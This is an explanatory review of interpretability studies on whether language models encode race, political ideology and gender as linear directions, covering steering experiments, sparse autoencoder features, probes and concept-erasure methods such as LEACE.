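In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and had Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 48 layers, approve or deny each application. The two applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, county, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. They used 15 names for each group.

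The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one, a difference well within chance. The model did use information in the applications, since it approved more of them at higher credit scores.

The activations nevertheless differed. Tripathy and Buckmann took the activation h at the last token and calculated, for each layer,

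μ = mean(h with Black-associated name − h with white-associated name)

The vector μ is the difference of means for matched pairs. Its length grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race but learns to keep it out of its decisions.

The growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it could come from a general growth in the activations. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. The drop at the end could come from the rescaling that models of this kind apply to their activations just before predicting a word.

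To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they steered the model by adding αμ to its activations, with α up to 40. Without steering, the model approved 32 applicants with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names across 100 pairs. Adding 40μ at layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of the 32 approvals into denials. Steering at early or late layers had little effect.

Adding μ once has the same effect as changing the name does on average. Adding it 40 times shifts the activation by roughly 40% of the activation's size, which no change of name would do. The result shows that a strong push along this direction can change the model's decisions, which is compatible with the earlier finding that real names hardly affect them.

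The effect was also asymmetric. The table compares the results of the four tests with those expected if the direction ran from white to Black and moving towards Black made approval less likely.

| Name and original decision | Steering | Expected result | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated, approved | Towards Black | Denial | Nearly all denied |
| Black-associated, approved | Towards white | Still approved | Few changes |
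| White-associated, denied | Towards Black | Still denied | Few changes |
| Black-associated, denied | Towards white | Approval | Few changes |

If there is a single axis, steering the two groups in opposite directions should have opposite effects, so only the last row is surprising. Tripathy and Buckmann instead expected a symmetric model to reverse its decision equally often for approved applicants of both groups. The last row may be unrelated to race, because many denied applicants may have had credit so far below the cut-off that the same amount of steering was too weak to get them approved.

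As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and changed far fewer decisions. This is good evidence that the names differ more between groups than within them, but weaker evidence about steering, because multiplying a shorter vector by the same α gives a smaller push. Scaling the placebo vectors to the length of μ would have made the comparison fairer. The second row of the table partly addresses this, since a push of the same size in the opposite direction left most approvals unchanged.

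In a further test, they took μ from late layers and added it at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 changed all 32 approvals with an α of only 10, which they take as evidence that the late difference still carries information relevant to the decision. But the late vectors are much longer, so even a smaller multiple of them can be a larger change.

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the main tests on two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models treated the two groups of names alike, and in both the difference vector grew across the layers. In Qwen, however, the asymmetry reversed. Steering was most effective for applicants with Black-associated names, and it worked in later layers than in Gemma. In Llama, steering did not reliably change decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability below 0.5, which suggests that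 steering had disrupted its output more generally.

### A feature for Black patients

Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features at four layers of Gemma-3-12B. They ranked the features by how much they varied with the racial association of the name, after controlling for the financial details. The top features had no recognisable connection to race.

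In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) did find such a feature in two earlier Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran hospital discharge notes through each model and recorded each SAE feature's highest value in each note. They then trained a probe to predict from these values whether the patient had reported being Black or white. In both models, the probe's most predictive feature responded to terms such as "African-American". On its own, this feature had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

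Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race, so the feature must also have responded to other things. It responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model.

They then increased the feature's activation while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. The models had to state the patient's race and say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. With steering, the smaller model described the patient as Black in every answer, and the larger one did so in 78% of its answers. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points for the smaller model and 80 for the larger one. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

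The feature is active on gunshot wounds, so it may itself carry information about violence. Increasing it could therefore have raised the predicted risk directly, rather than by making the models represent the patients as Black. To separate these possibilities, researchers could remove the part of the direction associated with violence and check whether the rest still changes both answers.

Steering towards white patients changed the predicted risk by −1 and 9 percentage points. The comparison isn't fully fair, because Ahsan and Wallace had to use later layers. In the middle layers they found no feature specific to white as a race, only ones that were also active on phrases such as "white blood cell".

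Several differences between the two studies could explain why only one of them found a race feature. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that their SAEs may have been too small or that information about race may be spread across many features, but they tested neither possibility. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since Ahsan and Wallace also used SAEs with about 16,000 features.

A more promising explanation is that some of the medical notes stated the patient's race, while the mortgage applications contained only names. Neither study tested this, but Nguyen and Tan ran a related test without SAEs. They searched for a subspace of Gemma 2B's activations that represented the race suggested by an applicant's name. To test a subspace, they replaced the part of one applicant's activation inside it with the same part of another applicant's, then checked whether the model decided as it would have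 if the names had been swapped. With the best subspace, it did so 85% of the time. A subspace learned from names did no better than a random baseline on prompts that stated the applicant's race.

That model therefore seems to use at least partly different representations for names and labels. An SAE could have a feature for the words "African-American" but none for names associated with Black Americans.

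The task may matter as well. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. Ablating the feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. They also had the models assess realistic medical cases in which the researchers had stated each patient's race. There, ablating a larger set of race features changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%, and an instruction to disregard race usually worked better. A race feature can thus be important in one task and hardly matter in another, but this doesn't explain why the mortgage study found no such feature at all.

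The studies also used different models and different ways of selecting features. A fairer comparison would run the same SAE on mortgage applications that signal race through the applicant's name and on otherwise identical ones that state it directly.

### Removing race from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether neutralising directions for race and gender would make hiring decisions fairer. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate.

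In a simple version of the task, these instructions kept the gaps between groups small. The gaps grew to as much as 12 percentage points when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, adding details about Meta increased the racial gap from 2 to 11 points. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference in the three commercial models where Karvonen and Marks tried it.

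For the internal intervention, they used four models with open weights: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. They found the directions in a separate set of artificial decision problems. At each layer, they subtracted the two groups' average activations, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scaled the vector to length 1. They then changed every activation h to

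h′ = h − (h · w − m) w

where w is the direction and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average scores along it. Ordinary ablation would set every score to zero, whereas this formula sets it to m. In early trials, ordinary ablation had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, possibly because zero was far from the values they normally use.

The researchers applied the intervention for race and gender at every layer and token. It usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Gemma-2, but by 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one.

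Karvonen and Marks also tested the directions on résumés without names. They removed identifying details and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the directions derived from names greatly reduced this preference. This is the best evidence in these studies that a direction can represent something more general than a set of names. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges also differ in prestige, but it would be surprising if a direction found from names removed an effect of prestige.

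Other attempts to remove race have had more mixed results. Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's position in a race subspace with the average across applicants. This reduced Gemma 2B's racial bias by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, measured by how much its decisions varied with race for applicants with the same qualifications. The admissions subspace also reduced bias in hiring. But when they presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists, the same intervention reduced the overall acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. Neither this study nor Ahsan and Wallace's is a replication of Karvonen and Marks, because the methods, tasks and models differ, and Gemma 2B is much smaller than the models Karvonen and Marks used. Still, these results are a reason to retest a race direction in each new setting.

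### Does one axis run from white to Black?

Subtracting the average activation for white-associated names from the average for Black-associated names always produces a line between the two, so the line is not evidence that the model represents race as a scale. To support that claim, researchers would need to show that positions along the line have a consistent meaning.

The asymmetry in the mortgage study counts against a simple version of the claim, in which moving equally far in opposite directions has equal and opposite effects on approval. A model could still represent race along a single line, because the layers after the intervention don't respond in proportion to their input. Moving one way along the line could therefore affect approval more than moving the same distance the other way.

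The reversal in Qwen could arise because both models have an axis from white to Black but connect it to mortgage decisions in different ways. If so, a researcher who found the direction in one model could not predict its effects in another. The biases in the models' ordinary decisions also differ. When names signalled race, Gemma 2B favoured white applicants for university, the models in the hiring study favoured Black candidates, and Gemma-3-12B favoured neither group of mortgage applicants.

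The SAE feature for Black patients is either inactive or active to some positive degree, so it has no opposite and does not fit an axis with two ends. It could be inactive for a white patient, an Asian patient, or a note with no information about race. Ahsan and Wallace do not know why the middle layers had no matching feature for white patients. One possibility is that writers mention race less often when a person is white, which would make representing it less useful to a model.

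Most of these studies compare only Black and white people, so they cannot distinguish a direction for being Black from one for belonging to any racial minority. Suppose the average activations are (0, 0) for white people, (2, 0) for Black people, (0, 2) for Asian people and (1, 1) for Latino people. On the line from white to Black, Asian people would have the same score as white people, even though their activations differ. Latino people would fall halfway, but this would not mean that the model represents them as half Black and half white. In general, the differences between four groups can span up to three dimensions.

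Two of the studies cover more than two groups. Nguyen and Tan included Asian, Black, Latino and white applicants. For Gemma, they chose a subspace with 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions because that size worked best for reducing bias. A subspace that large could contain a great deal besides race, so the result doesn't show that race needs 500 dimensions.

Hu and colleagues trained probes with one direction per group. In a dataset of statements about minorities, the groups were Asian, Black, Latino and Native American, and the probes were about 75% accurate. In the medical notes, the groups were Asian, Black and white. Such a probe predicts the group with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter. Its direction for Black people therefore depends on which other groups are in the data. In the first dataset, this direction separates Black people from three other minorities,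 while the direction in the hiring study separates them from white people.

All of these studies also assign each name, text or patient to a single group. They offer no evidence about how a model represents someone with one Black and one white parent, or someone whom people classify differently in Brazil and the United States.

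## Is political identity a direction in language models?

Researchers who study politics have better records to work with than those who study gender or race. Congress publishes its members' votes, and their party membership is public, so researchers don't have to infer a legislator's politics from a name or a pronoun. But voting record and party are only two aspects of political identity, and most of the evidence concerns a few hundred American politicians.

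### Predicting how legislators vote

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) searched for a liberal–conservative direction using DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. Legislators who usually vote together get similar scores, and the scale runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

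The researchers prompted three small models for a statement by each of 552 politicians from the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including the president. Each prompt ended with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. For each head, they trained a linear probe on half of the politicians and used it to predict the scores of the other half.

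The best head's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real scores in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and 0.86 in Vicuna-7B. Probes that could also find curved patterns did about equally well. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best heads reached only about 0.15.

Most of the correlation could come from party alone, because the two parties hardly overlap in how they vote. If the parties were equal in size and every Republican had a higher score than every Democrat, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would still have a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.85, it would need a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The probes therefore probably pick up some differences between moderate and very conservative Republicans.

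The prompts also contained little besides a name, so the probes may have detected what a model associates with a well-known person. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) tested this by asking three models to spell the politicians' names backwards. The best heads still reached 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the political prompt. A name alone seems enough for these models to represent a politician's side, though the political prompt raises the scores.

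Kim and colleagues next applied their probes, without retraining them, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels rate articles from left to right. The probes therefore detected something that legislators and news outlets share, though it could be reputation, since outlets such as Fox News are as well known for their politics as senators are.

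The steering experiments are better evidence that the directions represent more than reputations. Kim and colleagues added multiples of the probe directions to between 16 and 96 attention heads while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each essay was. In an earlier check on 21 essays, its ratings had closely matched the average ratings of ten people. When they steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between the multiple and the rating was 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Multiples beyond the range they used made most of the text incoherent.

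Steering also worked on two events that happened after Llama-2's training data ended. One was a law promoting nuclear energy. The model's output supported the law for its environmental benefits when the model was steered left, and for restricting fuel imports from Russia and China when it was steered right. The model can't have memorised these positions from debates about the law.

In Llama-2, steering attention heads in the first 21 layers changed the essays, but steering heads in the last 11 layers had almost no effect, even though some of those heads also predicted votes well.

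### Republican and Democratic tweets

Tam used party membership as the label instead of a vote score, arguing that a vote score contains no information about how partisans talk. The tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The task is hard partly because many tweets have no political content, such as the "Happy Festivus" that Rand Paul, a Republican senator, tweets every December.

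The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers and reached an AUROC of 0.92 by layer 14. Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained for a change to affect the output. The AUROC at layer 18 fell only from 0.945 to 0.935 under cross-validation, which tests a probe on tweets left out of its training. That is still far above the result for the difference of means.

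Tam then steered the model while it completed 150 prompts on contested issues. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a description of a fairer and more effective system. When steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a $15 minimum wage, it cited an Economic Policy Institute study on the benefits to workers when steered left, and a Cato Institute study on the costs to families when steered right.

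Other answers did not move as expected. The model's answers opposed repealing Obamacare whether Tam steered it left or right. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to support adding seats to the Supreme Court, but steering left produced criticism of the plan and steering right produced an argument that it was constitutional. Tam describes the results mainly through examples, so it is hard to judge how often steering reversed the model's position.

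Steering also led the model to invent quotations from real people. Even the weakest push to the right produced a statement by Mo Brooks, then a Republican congressman, that Medicare for All would raise taxes by 20–30%. A push to the left produced one by Barack Obama. Tam could not find a source for these statements, but notes that the speakers tended to come from the side the model was steered toward. He concludes that the direction also encodes who speaks for which party.

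That conclusion is plausible, but the model also produced a fake newspaper byline when Tam ablated the direction. Small models often generate false details when they continue a sentence that sounds like news. Counting the fake quotations with and without steering would show how many steering causes.

Pushing the model along the direction changed its answers to some prompts that don't mention politics. Asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no clear partisan change.

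### One direction or several?

Tam's results seem mixed. Pushing along one direction was enough to change some answers from one political side to the other, but ablating the same direction did not make every answer neutral. After the ablation, the model's output still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care" and still included a warning that repealing Obamacare would cause a health crisis.

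These findings are compatible because steering along one direction can reverse a model's position even if removing that direction doesn't make the model neutral. Suppose a model's lean on an issue is the sum of two numbers in its activation, and a positive sum is conservative. An activation of (2, 1) has a lean of 3. Steering along the first direction by subtracting 4 gives (−2, 1), which has a lean of −1, so the model's position has reversed. Ablating that direction instead gives (0, 1), which still has a conservative lean of 1.

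The lean that remained in Tam's experiment could come from further dimensions, but Tam points out that later layers could also have restored the partisan information, or that the model could have a general left-wing bias that was never in this direction. The SAE features are more informative. Of the ten that contributed most to predicting party at layer 18, five clearly had partisan content. One responded to tweets about voting rights, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Democrats. Another responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy, and its top 30 were all by Republicans. The other five were harder to interpret, including one for angry rhetoric from both parties. The probe's single direction seems to combine several narrower themes.

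Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, set out to separate such themes. They object that a single left–right axis mixes up different questions, and give the example of France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it supports some left-wing economic policies. They defined four dimensions:

- economic, from equality (left) to markets (right);
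- diplomatic, from a global outlook to a national one;
- civil, from liberty to authority; and
- social, from progress to tradition.

The researchers looked for political directions in eight small models, using a left-wing and a right-wing statement that GPT-4o wrote about each of 970 news headlines. In Llama-3-8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. The researchers define equality as left-wing and authority as right-wing, so the similarity would be close to −1 if the two were opposite ends of a single axis. The value at layer 28 is much closer to 0, which suggests that the later layers represent economic and civil views almost independently.

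One reason for caution is that these directions came from principal component analysis, the least accurate of the study's three methods. The dimensions also cover different subjects, such as taxes for the economic one and guns and abortion for the civil one, so the directions may differ partly because the topics do. But separating the dimensions helped on statements from two other sources, where the probes for separate dimensions remained accurate while a probe trained on left and right in general became less accurate.

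Models may represent political stance both in general and by topic. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for distinguishing neurons that affect a model's stance on every political topic from those that affect only one. Within a single topic, a left-to-right scale can describe political stance fairly well. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports that in two models, left-wing, centrist and right-wing texts about the economy fell roughly in that order along one direction, as did texts about globalisation. The centrist texts also formed a dense band at right angles to this direction, so their position along it does not fully describe them.

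A political direction can also have different effects in different tasks. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered three models along directions that predict legislators' votes, as Kim and colleagues had done. Steering Llama-2-7B to the left made it classify most of a set of political statements as conservative, as a person on the far left might. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to the left usually made it classify more statements as liberal.

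Zhang also asked the models to predict whether a liberal would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and did the same for a conservative. For the liberal, they nearly always answered Biden, however they were steered. For the conservative, steering Llama-2 to the right made Biden more likely, while steering Llama-3.1 to the right made Trump more likely. Zhang suggests that models represent political language and voting in partly separate subspaces. A simpler explanation for the liberal result is that the prompt made the answer obvious, but this doesn't explain why steering had opposite effects on the two Llama models for the conservative.

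### What the political labels measure

Party membership can be clear even when ideology is disputed, because there are accepted ways to determine who belongs to a party. Susan Collins was a Republican in the 116th Congress because she had run as one and sat with the Republicans in the Senate. People who thought her too liberal did not deny this. No institution has similar authority to decide who is a conservative, and the essentialist and social theories of left and right give different criteria for deciding.

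Even party membership is sometimes unclear. Bernie Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats and has run for their presidential nomination, so a study with two labels must either count him as a Democrat or leave him out. But such cases are rare in Congress, and Tam's labels are about as reliable as social labels can be. Researchers can use them to check whether the probe is right about the party of a tweet's author, but not whether it is right about how conservative the tweet is.

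DW-NOMINATE scores legislators by who they vote with, regardless of why. A legislator who opposes her party's bills because they don't go far enough will often vote with the other party, so she can look like a moderate. This happened to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, two of the most left-wing members of the 116th Congress.

Other studies use labelled statements or questionnaires, and Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used both in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. They found directions using 2,560 texts labelled liberal or conservative, then measured the effect of steering with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that turns answers to 62 statements into a position on economic and social axes.

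| Label | Studies | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Kim and colleagues, Nourji, Zhang | Which legislators vote together | A radical who votes against her party can look moderate |
| Party membership | Tam | The author's party, applied to every tweet | A holiday greeting counts as Republican |
| Panel ratings | Kim and colleagues | How analysts see a news outlet's articles | The result depends on what they regard as the centre |
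| Stance of a statement | Hu and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues | Which side a text supports | Someone must first decide which positions belong to which side |
| Questionnaire position | Gurgurov and colleagues | Agreement with a fixed list of statements | Other questions or weights could give another position |

Whether a model is labelled left-wing or centrist can depend on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left, and their agreement fell steadily towards the right. But when nine leading models were asked to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with Die Mitte and the FDP, which the study classifies as centrist. A direction that predicts a model's questionnaire answers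 might therefore fail to predict its votes.

### Other countries and other decades

If a model has a general representation of left and right, a direction found with American politicians should also work in other countries. Kim and colleagues applied their Llama-2 probes to 411 parties outside the United States. The overall correlation with each party's position on a left–right scale was 0.53, compared with 0.87 for American legislators. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.92 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but negative in some countries. Each country's figure is based on only a few parties, so the highest and lowest may be partly due to chance. Still, the direction clearly worked best in English-speaking countries.

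Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The best attention heads reached correlations of 0.42 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for American legislators from the same years, so the age of the data does not explain the difference. The correlations may be lower because the European members are less famous, or because their left–right divide differs from the American one. Their votes also split over European integration, a second dimension that an American scale does not include.

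Most of the attention heads that best predicted American scores also best predicted European scores. Nourji takes this as evidence of a partly shared structure. The overlap does not show that the direction is the same, because each parliament had its own probes, and two probes on the same head can point in different directions.

Steering derived from texts in one language can also work in others. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the best single head in Llama-3.1-8B distinguished liberal from conservative texts with 90% accuracy. They then used differences of means from the English texts to steer 256 heads while the model answered the Political Compass Test. This moved the model's position in the intended direction in English and, they report, in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

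Pushing the model towards liberal or conservative answers often produced many unusable answers. On a test of 62 statements, pushing it towards liberal answers in Turkish at the medium strength raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8. Pushing it towards conservative answers in Romanian raised the average from 2.9 to 25.6. In English the average never rose above 1.4. A political position based on half of the statements is hard to compare with one based on all of them.

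Gurgurov and colleagues show that a push learned from English text affects answers in other languages, but a Turkish voter might not group those answers into left and right in the same way. The statements were all translated from one questionnaire, which the researchers describe as Western-centric. A model's answers can also change with the language, even without steering. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports average stance scores on 62 statements that ranged from −2.49 in Portuguese to 1.22 in Northern Sotho, on a scale where zero is neutral.

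There is less evidence about change over time. Nourji's probes worked about as well for Congresses from 1999 to 2005 as for the one that began in 2019, but Nourji trained separate probes for each Congress, and two decades is a short period. As Lewis and Lewis point out, American parties have reversed their positions on free trade while keeping their names. A better test would apply a probe trained on recent politics to 1980s speeches supporting free trade, when Republicans were its main supporters. The speeches should score as Republican if the direction followed the speaker's party, but might not if it followed today's party positions.

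### Could the directions track topic, vocabulary or speaker?

These directions could track the topics that politicians from each side discuss, the words they use, or who they are, rather than their politics. The studies address these possibilities to different degrees.

The backwards-spelling test is strong evidence that identity matters when prompts contain names. Kim and colleagues tested their probes on politicians left out of the probes' training data, but the language model's own training data probably included text about most of them. Tam did not put authors' names into the prompts, but a probe could still recognise individuals by their habits. The dataset contains many tweets by each member of Congress, and Tam does not describe keeping each member's tweets together in either the training set or the test set. A probe could therefore learn a senator's slogans or home state from some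 tweets and use them to classify others.

Topic is the most serious alternative explanation for the tweet results. A probe can do well by learning that Democrats tweet more about voting rights, without distinguishing support for a voting law from opposition to it. Date could also matter. Republicans were in opposition for only part of the period, so a feature for attacks on "the administration" that is activated most strongly by Republican tweets may partly detect that a tweet was written in the Biden years.

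Hu and colleagues controlled for topic better, because they paired each left-wing statement with a right-wing one about the same headline. But topic and ideology are hard to separate completely, since people judge ideology partly by attitudes to particular subjects. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) estimates that more positive coverage of Donald Trump moved both human and model annotators' ratings of news articles to the right, though the effect on human ratings narrowly missed statistical significance.

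Vocabulary is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o keywords such as "equality" and "market", so their probes could have learned to detect these words and their synonyms. The probes also did well on statements from other sources, which makes vocabulary less likely to be the whole explanation.

Tam's probe uses the activation at a tweet's last token, which in the first layers contains little information about the earlier words. Its low scores in the early layers therefore don't show that words alone are not enough to identify a party. A classifier that only counted words, like the one in Noël's study, would be a fairer test of that.

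The steering results are evidence against the simplest versions of all three alternatives. A direction that represented only a senator's name or the topic of voting rights probably would not change what a model wrote about the minimum wage. But the direction used for steering could still represent how each side's politicians and commentators usually write, which would explain both the invented quotations and the changed opinions. To separate style from opinion, researchers could have Republicans and Democrats argue for the same policy, keep each author's texts entirely in either the training set or the test set, and check whether the direction tracks the author's party or the policy.

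## Can a category be erased from a model's representations?

If a model stored gender in a single direction, removing that direction should make it impossible to infer gender from what remains. Researchers have been testing this since 2016, usually hoping to make a system fairer. Their results are also evidence about what the direction represented, because any information that survives its removal must have been stored elsewhere.

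### One direction after another

Bolukbasi and colleagues built their gender direction so that they could remove it. For words that aren't gendered by definition, such as "nurse", they subtracted each word's component along the direction, which reduced its score to zero. They also made these words equally close to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Two years later, Zhao and colleagues trained new word vectors that concentrated gender in the last number of each vector, which users could leave out.

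In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that both methods left most of the gender information in place. They chose the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", leaving out words like "mother". A standard algorithm then sorted the 1,000 words into two clusters without gender labels. In a second test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly leaning words and tested it on the other 4,000.

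| Test | Vectors from Bolukbasi and colleagues | Vectors from Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Words whose cluster matched their original lean | 99.9% before debiasing, 92.5% after | 100% in ordinary vectors, 85.6% in the new ones |
| Words that the classifier got right | 98.3% before debiasing, 88.9% after | 98.7% in ordinary vectors, 96.5% in the new ones |

Subtracting one component hardly changes the distances between most words. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender, but that the association doesn't depend on it.

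The tests used the words with the strongest leanings, so the figures would probably be lower for typical words. Each word's label came from its earlier score along the he–she direction, which mostly reflects stereotypes. The vectors for "nurse" and "caregiver" would be close together even without such stereotypes, because both words describe people who look after others. Some of what the classifier recovered may therefore be ordinary meaning that correlates with gender, and removing it would make the vectors worse at representing words.

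Iterative nullspace projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, keeps removing directions until no linear classifier can predict the label. Each round trains a new classifier and projects the activations onto its nullspace, the set of vectors that score zero along the classifier's direction. Elazar and colleagues used this method for amnesic probing.

The earlier example shows why one round of removal may not be enough. Its first number is party plus topic, and its second is topic alone. The best probe for party is (1, −1), but the parties' averages differ along (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction leaves both numbers equal to the topic plus half of the party value, so a second probe can still predict party. Removing the second probe's direction as well sets both numbers to zero, which also erases the topic.

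In real models, the method can delete many more dimensions than necessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used it to remove information about parts of speech from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. After 20 rounds, it had deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Their own method needed to delete only 17 dimensions to prevent this.

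### Why equal averages are enough

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) relies on a proof by Belrose and colleagues that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. Researchers call this state linear guardedness.

A linear classifier gives each activation h a score w · h + b, so a group's average score is the score of its average activation. Most training methods minimise a convex measure of error, which means that the error for an average of several scores is never larger than the average of their errors. Replacing everyone's activation with the average for their gender therefore can't increase the classifier's average error. If women and men have the same average activation, this replacement gives everyone the same score, so a constant guess can do at least as well as any linear classifier.

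The proof also works in the other direction. Suppose that a logistic-regression classifier starts from a constant guess, with w = 0. As w moves away from zero, its error changes at the rate

−q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where q is the share of women, μ₁ is their average activation and μ₀ is the average for men. Unless the two averages are equal, this rate is not zero, so some small change in w lowers the error and the classifier beats the constant guess.

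There are many ways to make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Its formula is

h′ = h − M⁺PM(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix M rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part of the rescaled activation that is correlated with the label, and M⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from h.

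For a label with two values, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − (v · (h − μ)) δ

where δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and v is the direction of the best least-squares predictor of the label, scaled so that v · δ = 1. LEACE thus uses two directions, one to estimate the label and another to subtract it. In the example with party and topic, v measures party without the topic, and LEACE subtracts exactly that amount from the first number. Both numbers then equal the topic. Ablation along (1, 0) would also make the averages equal, but it would set the first number to zero and so delete the topic from it as well.

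The choice of erasure method affects conclusions about what a model relies on. When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing for parts of speech in BERT, nullspace projection damaged the model's predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE damaged them most at layer 11. They also removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B. LEACE raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while SAL, an older method that also aims at linear guardedness, raised it to 3.24. Using SAL alone would therefore have overestimated how much the model depended on part-of-speech information.

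### Nurses and surgeons after erasure

Linear guardedness is weaker than it sounds. For example, suppose W is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, Z is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the model's activation for each person is (W, Z).

| Person | Share of the group | Activation | Activation after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Male nurse | 10% | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) |
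| Female surgeon | 10% | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Male surgeon | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) |

The women's average activation is (0.8, 1) and the men's is (0.2, 0), so δ = (0.6, 1). The second number is gender itself, so the best predictor simply looks at that number. LEACE therefore gives

h′ = (W, Z) − (Z − 0.5)(0.6, 1) = (W − 0.6(Z − 0.5), 0.5)

The second number is now the same for everyone. The first averages 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.5 for women and 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.5 for men, so logistic regression can do no better than give everyone a 50% chance of being a woman.

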